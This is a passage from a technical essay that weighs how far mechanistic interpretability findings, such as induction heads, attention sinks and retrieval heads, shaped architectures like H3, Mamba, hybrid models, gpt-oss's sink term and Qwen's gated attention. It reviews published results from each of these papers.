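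| Combine fine-tuned models, weighting each layer by its sensitivity | Not given | Stronger combined model; no figure |
| Fine-tune only language-sensitive neurons | Not given | "Significant gains" from updating under 1% of the model |
| Fine-tune 0.01% of the parameters, in the layers with the most influential attention heads | Not given | Significantly better understanding; no figure |
| Skip unimportant tokens in step-by-step reasoning | Full reasoning | Substantially shorter, with negligible loss; no figure |
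| Store sensitive layers at higher numerical precision | Same precision in every layer | Better trade-off between memory and accuracy; no figure |

The survey doesn't identify a state-of-the-art model in any of these seven examples, or anywhere else in its discussion of capability and efficiency. It shows that researchers have tried many uses for interpretability and that many report success, but not that any of the gains reached the best models. The percentages in the table are the share of the model that researchers updated, not the amount saved. In the steering-vector example, a developer would still have to generate and score the answers used in training.

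Many of the efficiency papers also use a loose form of interpretability. Of the 38 papers listed under efficient inference, which means running a trained model with fewer resources, 28 locate important parts of the network mainly by "magnitude analysis", which ranks parts by measurements such as activation strength or attention score size. An engineer can use such a ranking to find a layer that barely changes its input, remove it, and confirm that the model still works. Removing the layer is a causal test of whether the model needs it, and may save money, but it doesn't explain what any part of the model does. Five of the 38 mainly use circuit discovery, which comes closer to an explanation.

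The list for efficient training has a different weakness. Sixteen of its 27 papers analyse or monitor a model without intervening in it. One is Nanda's 2023 research on grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic first memorises its examples and much later learns a general rule. He found a measure that shows the rule forming before the network's test results improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such measures could help developers decide whether to continue or stop a training run, and researchers have since tried a similar approach on models that send each token through only some of their components. But Nanda wrote in the post about publishing that he would be "pretty surprised" if his grokking work were directly useful for capability.

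Model size is a further obstacle. According to Zhang and colleagues, tracing a behaviour to individual components takes a prohibitive amount of computation in models above 100 billion parameters, so researchers have to settle for coarser methods. Reading activations takes less computation than testing components one by one, and in February 2026 Goodfire published an account of collecting them from a trillion-parameter model. Altering a model's components can also damage its other abilities. The survey cites a 2025 experiment by Yu and Ananiadou in which changing very few neurons substantially worsened a model's general command of language. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who improves a model's mathematical reasoning this way also test its general knowledge and safety.

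## Whether induction heads led to better architectures

Chan softened his view because of a line of research that runs from induction heads to Mamba. The engineers wrote down which ideas they had borrowed from interpretability and published enough measurements for others to estimate how much those ideas helped.

### How an induction head works

A model given the text "Harry Potter saw Harry", with each word as one token, has to predict what follows the second "Harry". Two attention heads in different layers can do this together.

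1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream. The vector for "Potter" now records that "Harry" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the final "Harry". Its query matches any token that came straight after a "Harry", so it matches the key for "Potter".
3. The induction head puts most of its attention on "Potter", copies it, and raises the score for "Potter" as the next token.

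The induction head can't do this alone, because the starting vector for "Potter" contains nothing about the word before it. The two heads work even if "Harry Potter" never appeared in training, since the same steps complete any repeated pair of words. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this to identify induction heads. They gave a model the same random sequence of tokens twice, and looked for heads that, during the second pass, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

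Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error, and an advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

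The change also affected how models predicted ordinary text. After the jump, a model was better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and a model that copies from earlier text should predict "Dursley" again.

The timing might still have another cause. A model might learn at that point to combine its layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head's key mixed the current token's key with the previous one:

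$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. The change gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and larger models acquired it earlier than before.

Olsson and colleagues also disabled attention heads in small trained models. In models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had multilayer perceptrons, induction heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they accounted for most of the in-context learning was weaker. The researchers didn't run this test on their largest models, and they described their evidence there as correlational.

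*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the test to somewhat larger models by disabling every induction head while the models predicted invented token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These sequences suit induction, though, so the result doesn't show how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on induction.

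*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training produces induction heads. It proves that training a simplified transformer moves the weights within only 19 dimensions. In experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for an induction head's appearance. The time a head takes to appear grows with the square of the input length.

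People who design model architectures have more reason to care whether a model predicts language worse without induction heads, or some equivalent, than whether these heads account for most in-context learning.

### What state space models were missing

An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. While generating, a transformer also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token. A state space model avoids both costs because its state has a fixed size. Leaving out a term that passes the input straight through, its update is

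$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $A$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B$ sets what enters it, and $C$ sets what the model reads out. In the models of 2022, these matrices were the same at every token. This made training fast, but the model had to treat important and unimportant tokens alike.

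Such models did well on audio and poorly on language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced H3, investigated why by training two-layer models on two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once within a short random sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence lists pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then repeats one key, such as "a", and the model must output the value paired with it, "2".

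| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

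$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

As in attention, learned matrices turn the input into $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The shift model moves each entry of its state down one place per token, so the layer can combine the previous token's key with the current token's value. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and one part of the layer responds to "a". At "3", the shifted key indicates that the previous token was "a", and multiplying by it passes "3" to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by $Q$ outputs the stored "3".

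The shift does what a previous-token head does. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how a two-layer transformer solves associative recall, and note that its first attention layer approximates a shift matrix. They say Olsson and colleagues inspired this construction. They also say that others had proposed their toy tasks as "a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers".

To test H3 on real text, researchers trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens with identical settings and compared their perplexity, a measure of error that is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with attention in two of its twelve layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

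Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. It also averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tests, against GPT-Neo's 54.6%. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

Another team had trained GPT-Neo, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. When Fu and colleagues trained both designs themselves at 125 million parameters, the hybrid's lead in perplexity shrank from 0.9 after 5 billion tokens to 0.5 after 15 billion. Chan would expect a shrinking lead from an advance that doesn't last, though these runs were very short.

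### Hyena and Mamba

Some of the same researchers soon generalised H3. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, replaced its two state space models with a longer chain of operations:

$$z^1_t = v_t, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(w^n * z^n)_t, \qquad y_t = z^{N+1}_t$$

The model computes $v$ and each $x^n$ from the input. The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, here a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens, with weights from the filter $w^n$. Each round therefore gathers information from across the text and multiplies it by something the model computed from the current token. H3 is roughly the case with two rounds. In Hyena, a small network generates the filters, so they can be as long as the text without adding parameters.

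Poli and colleagues made the toy tasks harder by using more symbols and much longer sequences, and described them as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 0.6%. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind Hyena, wrote in its blog post *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) that the work "would not have been possible without" advances in long-sequence models, new ways to specify long convolutions, and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

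With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, against 9.1 for a transformer, using about 18% fewer operations. At the smaller size tested, it used almost as many operations as the transformer. A Hyena layer was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but slower on short texts.

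The result most favourable to interpretability is Poli and colleagues' finding that the toy tasks ranked architectures in the same order as performance on the Pile. If that holds generally, designers can discard bad ideas after minutes of training instead of days.

Gu and Dao (2023) weakened this evidence in their *Mamba* paper. In their tests, H3 and Hyena did about equally well on the induction task. When they put Hyena's filters into an H3 model of about 350 million parameters, perplexity on real text fell only from 10.30 to 10.24. Hyena's large lead at recall over very long sequences made little difference to ordinary language modelling at that scale.

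Gu and Dao thought that earlier models had a more basic fault, which was that they updated the state in the same way whatever the token. They demonstrated it with selective copying, a task in which a model must remember certain tokens and ignore irrelevant ones scattered at random between them. H3 scored 57.0%, and H3 with Hyena's filters scored 30.1%. Mamba, which scored 99.8%, computes part of its update from the current token:

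$$s_t = \bar A_t s_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

$$\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I\big)\,\Delta_t B_t$$

The subscripts on $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ mark what changed, because the model now calculates these three from $x_t$. The entries of $A$ are negative, so a large $\Delta_t$ makes $\bar A_t$ nearly zero, and the model drops its old state in favour of the current token. A small $\Delta_t$ keeps the old state and ignores the current token, which is useful for a filler such as "um". In the simplest case, the update becomes

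$$s_t = (1-g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from $x_t$. This is a gate, a standard component of older recurrent networks.

Gu and Dao called induction heads "a simple task from the mechanistic interpretability lens" that predicts in-context learning surprisingly well. They trained a small Mamba model on induction sequences of 256 tokens, and its accuracy remained perfect on sequences of more than a million. No other architecture they tested worked beyond twice its training length, although memory limits stopped them from testing attention beyond 16,384 tokens. However, the task requires little memory. Mamba's fixed-size state can't hold unlimited text, so the model would eventually fail to repeat a long passage that a transformer could copy.

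Most of Mamba's improvement on language came from the dependence on the current token. A model with about 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 10.93 when $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ were all fixed, 9.81 when only $\Delta$ depended on the token, and 8.71 when all three did. A 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3% on common-sense and language tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, scored 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion.

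Mamba roughly matched a stronger transformer recipe than Pythia's at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its clearest advantage was generating text four to five times as fast as a similar transformer. Gu and Dao noted that they had not tested whether Mamba would remain competitive at 7 billion parameters and beyond.

### Hybrids in current models

Developers have since tried much larger models, but they usually keep some attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two recent designs. Some developers, including NVIDIA and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, place a few ordinary attention layers among more efficient layers. Others combine the more efficient layers with sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens, so memory use stays constant as the text grows.

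Many of the cheaper layers use linear attention, which adds each new key and value to a single fixed-size matrix instead of storing them all. The simplest version only ever adds, so old information clutters the matrix. The gated delta rule, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2025 as an improvement on Mamba's successor, also removes information:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

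Here $S_t$ is the matrix, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the current key and value. The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks every entry in the matrix, while $\beta_t$ controls how fully the new value replaces the one already stored under that key. The model computes both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, as Mamba does with $\Delta_t$.

Several model families now use one of these approaches. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 public models from four hybrid families. Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next use layers based on the gated delta rule for most of their depth, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2 layers for most of its depth. Zamba2 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention blocks that it reuses at several depths.

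The largest hybrid in that study has 397 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the largest Mamba that Gu and Dao tested. Developers still choose layers descended from H3 and Mamba for large models, so in at least this sense the layers have now met Chan's test of persisting with scaling.

Part of the gain follows from the design. If a developer replaces three of every four attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state, the store of keys and values grows only a quarter as fast, so the model can handle longer texts or more users at once on the same chips. Short texts benefit less. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* cites earlier work in which linear attention was faster than ordinary attention only for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more.

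Some developers report better quality as well. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the researchers behind the open model Olmo Hybrid conclude that hybrids "dominate transformers" on benchmarks and long texts. Their theoretical explanation is that a hybrid can learn more types of function than a transformer, so more solutions are available in training. The post likens this to the Bitter Lesson. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having found a mechanism inside a trained model. The researchers were also arguing for wider use of their own design.

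The newest models are harder to use as evidence. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in October 2026 in a post that mostly listed benchmark gains. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model shares a base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, its improvement over K3 came from that training and isn't evidence for any attention design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a context of a million tokens. Layers that use less compute are attractive at that length, but developers have other ways to reduce the compute that attention needs. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are hybrids.

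### Dividing the credit

The three papers that started this line of work all credit interpretability, but Tri Dao is an author of each, so they are closer to one research circle's account of its influences than to three independent confirmations.

**From induction heads to H3.** Interpretability contributed most in this case. Fu and colleagues took the induction task from Olsson and colleagues, whose work also gave them a reason to think that failing it would matter for language. Their other task, associative recall, comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, so Chan was right that toy recall tasks are older than interpretability work on transformers. The older task would also have exposed the weakness, but less clearly, since S4D scored 86.0% on recall and only 35.6% on induction.

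Most of H3's parts came from outside interpretability. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention and the diagonal model from S4D, and they wrote a new algorithm to make the layer run fast on modern chips. The shift is the part most closely tied to interpretability, since it copies what a previous-token head does. Gu and Dao point out that the shift amounts to a standard local convolution, which mixes each token with its immediate neighbours. Researchers at Google had already added short convolutions to a transformer's queries, keys and values in 2021, after an automated search found that they helped. Someone would probably have tried the same in a state space model without knowing about induction heads, though perhaps some months later.

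This is also the part that later architectures kept. Hyena, Mamba and most gated delta layers include a short convolution. The convolution may save the model some work rather than give it a new ability. When researchers removed the short convolutions from Mamba, it could still learn one recall task by developing a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's.

To design Hyena, Poli and colleagues used harder versions of the toy tasks from this line of research, but they took its long filters from earlier work on convolutions. They probably would not have built Hyena in this form without H3. But Hyena's gain over H3 on ordinary text was tiny in Gu and Dao's comparison, and current hybrid models mostly use other layers, so little of today's performance depends on Hyena.

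Chan's doubts are strongest about the step from H3 to Mamba. Gu and Dao used two tasks as motivating examples, induction and selective copying, but selective copying more directly tests the ability to ignore irrelevant tokens. They adapted selective copying from a 2016 copying task, and other researchers had used essentially the same version in 2019. They based their choice of $\Delta_t$ on the gates of older recurrent networks.

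The main obstacle was slow training rather than ignorance of the problem. Earlier designers kept the update fixed for that reason, according to Gu and Dao, who had already let $\Delta$ vary over time in a 2020 paper with others. Mamba became practical when the two found a way to compute the variable update inside a chip's fastest memory. Since the older gates and copying tasks were available, somebody would probably have built a similar model once this was possible.

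Chan also points out that Gu and Dao didn't use the measurements from Anthropic's paper. This is a weaker argument, because an engineer can learn from a discovery without using the test that established it, and they did train models on a version of the same behaviour.

The idea of keeping a few attention layers in a hybrid model didn't come from interpretability either. Gated State Spaces already had a hybrid version before H3, and Fu and colleagues included it in their comparison, where the transformer's perplexity was 20.6.

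| Main layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3's perplexity was 3.0 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces when neither model had attention layers, but only 0.2 points lower when each had two. This is probably because attention layers can form induction heads themselves, so the state space layers no longer need the ability that H3 was designed to add. Companies adopted the design with attention layers, where the idea H3 took from research on induction heads helped less. The comparison covers only one small model of each type, and a larger test might give a different result.

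The gated delta rule builds on the delta rule, which dates from 1960 and which researchers put into linear attention in 2021, before Anthropic published its work on induction heads. Yang and colleagues also built on Mamba's successor, so the H3 work had some influence, but the ideas from interpretability reached them only indirectly, through several earlier steps.

Chan's original claim is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2023. Large open models now contain layers descended from designs whose creators credited interpretability, and those layers process long texts with less computation. It is easier to defend the claim that interpretability has made no major counterfactual contribution. Without the research on induction heads, H3 might have arrived somewhat later or looked different, but developers would probably still have reached hybrids similar to today's.

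## Findings about attention that changed how models are built and run

Engineers have modified attention as well as replaced it. Many of the changes followed a discovery about what particular heads do, and some are now in models from OpenAI and Alibaba. How far they support the claim that mechanistic interpretability has made the best models more capable depends partly on whether the discovery explained a cause inside the model, as Barez and colleagues require, or was a measurement any engineer might have made. It also depends on whether the change made the model more capable or only cheaper to run.

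### Why attention sinks form

An attention head turns its scores into shares with the softmax function. If $x_j$ is the score for token $j$, that token's share is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

A head's attention shares always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head fetches the opening bracket that matches a closing one, and the text so far is "the cat sat". With no bracket to fetch, all three words score 0. Each gets a third of the attention, and the head adds a meaningless mixture of the three to the residual stream. Lower scores don't help, because three scores of −5 also give each word a third.

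The head needs a harmless token to attend to. Suppose a start marker comes before "the" and scores 5, while the three words each score 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4 and $e^0$ is 1, the marker gets 148.4/151.4, or 98% of the attention, and each word gets 0.66%. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave this explanation and introduced the name "attention sink". The paper argues that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Image models also have sinks, usually on patches of plain background.

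### StreamingLLM

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which takes up more memory as the text grows. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens in the cache. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, which means the model's predictions were useless. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

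The bracket example shows what went wrong. Without the start marker, each word's share of attention rises from 0.66% to 33%, and the head adds the mixture that the sink had kept out. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks still gave a perplexity of only 5.60. The model therefore needed tokens in those positions, but their meaning hardly mattered.

StreamingLLM keeps the sink tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It needs no extra training and worked on streams of up to 4 million tokens. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative that worked, recomputing the keys and values of the recent tokens at every step. This saves computation, but the model still can't use anything that has left the cache, so a chatbot could keep talking all day but would forget earlier parts of the conversation.

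This arguably counts as mechanistic interpretability because the researchers found a pattern inside the model, proposed a cause, and tested it by removing and replacing tokens. They also used the explanation to decide which tokens to keep. But perplexity rose sharply exactly when the first tokens left the cache, and an engineer who noticed this might have put them back without any theory. Han and colleagues published the same combination of first and recent tokens in 2023, so the method would probably have appeared at about the same time anyway.

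The work meets the causal definition, but its explanation is shallow because it gives a reason for heads to use a sink without showing how the weights produce one. A more detailed account came only after engineers had been using sinks for more than two years. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing one term from the attention scores, the query bias, drastically weakened the sink in a model of 124 million parameters.

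Developers have since trained models on much longer texts, which reduces the need for StreamingLLM. They have also begun to change the architecture so that attention heads work without a sink token.

### The sink term in gpt-oss

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that the attention shares no longer have to sum to one. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a 160-million-parameter model, which still needed some of its first tokens. They had more success putting a learned dummy token at the start of every training text. Keeping that single token in the cache during streaming gave a perplexity of 18.01, only slightly better than the 18.05 of an ordinary model that kept its first four tokens.

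A few months later, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reported a similar experiment on GPT-2, with an extra learned key and value in each head. Most of the attention went to the extra key.

OpenAI used a simpler version in gpt-oss, a pair of open models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters that it released in August 2025. Each head learns one number, $s$, and the share of token $j$ becomes

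$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share that goes to $s$ and doesn't rescale the other shares. If $s$ is 0 and the three words in the example each score −5, each word gets 0.66% of the attention instead of a third, so the head doesn't need a start marker.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's proposal and the research on attention sinks. This is unusually direct evidence that a finding about the inside of models reached a leading developer. The term may be most useful in the gpt-oss layers where each token can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, because the first token soon drops out of range, much as it dropped out of the cache in the Llama-2 experiment. Su and colleagues note that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model has the same kind of term.

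But OpenAI doesn't compare gpt-oss with and without the term. The larger model came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on reasoning tests, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the term contributed to that. It may have improved ability, made training steadier, or done very little.

OpenAI might also have added the term without any research on sinks. Miller's proposal grew out of work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Engineers had noticed that a few activations were far larger than the rest, which made compression hard, and had traced them to attention heads that were learning to output almost nothing. But that work also identified a cause inside the model, so a supporter of interpretability could count it as interpretability research.

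*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the first token still acts as an attention sink in the smaller gpt-oss model despite the sink term, more strongly in some layers than in others. The paper hypothesizes that the model uses the first token to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which the sink term can't do because it has no value vector. If this is right, sinks form only partly because attention heads have no relevant information to retrieve.

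### Gated attention

A team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models measured a similar change much more thoroughly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put a gate after attention. If $y$ is the average of the values that a head has computed for a token, the gated output is

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream after rescaling, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ turns each entry of $xW$ into a number between 0 and 1. A head with no useful information to retrieve can multiply its output by numbers near zero, whichever tokens it attended to.

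The researchers compared more than 30 variants, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative perceptrons, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, so these models used about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The longest training runs covered 3.5 trillion tokens. The table shows some of the 15-billion-parameter models after training on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

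| Change | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 5.953 | 58.45 | Not given |
| Gate after attention | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| Gate on the values, before attention averages them | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |
| Gate after attention that never falls below one half | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |

The gate after attention and the extra heads each added about 200 million parameters, so the gate's advantage doesn't come from size. A smaller gate, with one number per head, added only 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.792. The gates made the model less than 2% slower.

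This makes the models more capable with nearly the same compute, but the gain may shrink with more training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. The second improvement is about half the first, though part of the difference may be due to the different batch sizes and learning rates used in the two pairs of runs.

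The gate's effect on stability may matter more at scale. In a deeper model trained on a trillion tokens, training failed at a high learning rate without the gate. With the gate, training worked at the same rate and gave a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at a lower rate.

The largest improvement was on long texts. The researchers trained the models further on texts of about 32,000 tokens, then stretched the positional encodings to cover 128,000 without more training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the gated model scored 58.82 at the full length and the ordinary one scored 31.65. At 32,000 tokens, before the stretching, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ordinary one 79.50, so sinks seem to do little harm at lengths the model has trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model's sinks adapt badly to changed positional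 encodings, but they have no rigorous explanation.

Alibaba put the gate in every ordinary attention layer of Qwen3-Next, the hybrid model it released in September 2025, so the gate is now in a large model that people use. The gate's developers have also published controlled tests of what it adds, while OpenAI has not published such tests for its sink term.

It is less clear that interpretability was responsible for the gain. Removing the attention sink, the large share of attention that goes to the first token, can't explain most of it. The gate on the values achieved 78% of the improvement in perplexity while the first token still got 30% of the attention. The gate that never falls below one half achieved almost half the improvement but barely reduced the sink.

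The researchers' other explanation is that a head multiplies its input by its value matrix and then by its output matrix, with only averaging in between. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix of limited rank, so a gate between the two steps lets the head compute things it otherwise couldn't. An engineer can see this from the equations without looking inside a trained model.

The team also seems to have found the gate through ordinary experiments. While testing an earlier design that used gates to choose between experts, they found that much of the benefit remained with only one expert. They then compared gates in different positions and looked at attention sinks to explain the results. Gates have been common since the recurrent networks of the 1990s, and another team had already put one after attention.

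Bondarenko and colleagues had already added gates to smaller language and image models in 2023, specifically to help attention heads do nothing. They wanted to make the models easier to compress, but they started from an explanation of what the heads were doing. Qiu and colleagues call this the closest work to theirs, but they don't say that it gave them the idea. It shows that interpretability could have led to their gate, and it is the best evidence that it did, though that evidence is weak.

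### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

Some heads do retrieve information from the text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that find facts in long texts. They hid a sentence, such as a tip to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park, in unrelated text and asked the model about it. As the model answered, they counted how often each head put most of its attention on the token in the hidden sentence that the model was about to output. They classed a head as a retrieval head if it did this for at least a tenth of the sentence's tokens.

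The researchers tested models from four families, and about 3% to 6% of the heads qualified as retrieval heads. When the researchers disabled these heads to check that they caused the behaviour, the models made up fluent but false answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. With about 50 retrieval heads disabled, every model scored below 50% at finding the sentence, while disabling random heads did much less damage.

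This is mechanistic interpretability by almost any definition, because the researchers identified components with a particular job and confirmed that job by intervention. They also cited induction heads as an inspiration. StreamingLLM deletes the middle of a text from every head's cache, including the caches of the few retrieval heads that need it, so the researchers suggested that future methods take these heads into account.

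Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, built such a method. It keeps the full cache for some heads, and keeps only the sinks and recent tokens for the rest. To choose the heads, the researchers mixed two versions of each head's output:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{attention to sinks and recent tokens}$$

They froze the model and trained only the $\alpha$ values, using long texts that contained ten random passwords for the model to repeat. Training penalised both changes in the model's final activations and large values of $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ that stayed high marked a head that needed the full cache.

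| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Memory use | Up to 2.55 times lower | Up to 1.67 times lower |
| Generation speed | Up to 2.18 times faster | Up to 1.50 times faster |
| LongBench average, all heads full | 37.52 | 40.08 |
| LongBench average, DuoAttention | 34.49 | 40.21 |

LongBench is a set of 21 tasks on long texts. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for Llama-3 but understates the loss for Llama-2, which was 8% of its score. Averages also hide losses on single tasks. Llama-2's score for summarising conversations fell from 42.1 to 33.1, and Llama-3's score on a Chinese classification task fell from 38 to 30, though Llama-3 improved on some other tasks. The gain is in efficiency, since the same model can handle longer texts on the same chip.

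Far more heads needed a full cache than the roughly 5% that Wu and colleagues had identified. This is partly because several heads in Llama-3 share each cache, so if one of them is a retrieval head, the whole group's cache has to be kept. But each head in Llama-2-7B has its own cache, so some heads must use distant tokens in ways that counting copied tokens doesn't detect.

A sceptic can say that DuoAttention is a pruning method, not an application of interpretability. Its designers adapted the search from earlier work on removing filters from image models, and it would work even if nobody knew what any head did. The search also found the right heads more reliably than measurements of attention did. The case for crediting interpretability is that the designers knew what to search for. Training the $\alpha$ values on ordinary text gave much worse results, because a model can predict most words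 from the few before them. The designers chose passwords because they knew that some heads fetch distant facts, and the work on sinks had shown them what the other heads still needed.

These are not independent successes, because Guangxuan Xiao helped write the papers on StreamingLLM, retrieval heads and DuoAttention.

The Llama models in these tests are now old, and many newer models, such as hybrids, have a smaller cache by design. Researchers still find retrieval heads in newer models and have begun to use them to make models more capable. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) disabled the retrieval heads in a copy of a model and recorded the copy's answers to ordinary prompts. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to the copy's.

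On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, this raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Disabling the same number of other heads instead raised the score to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on having found the right heads. The result was weaker on Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, less than the 45.86 reached by disabling heads at random. The gain in ability comes directly from a mechanistic finding, but it is small, and the models are far below the state of the art.

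### Engram

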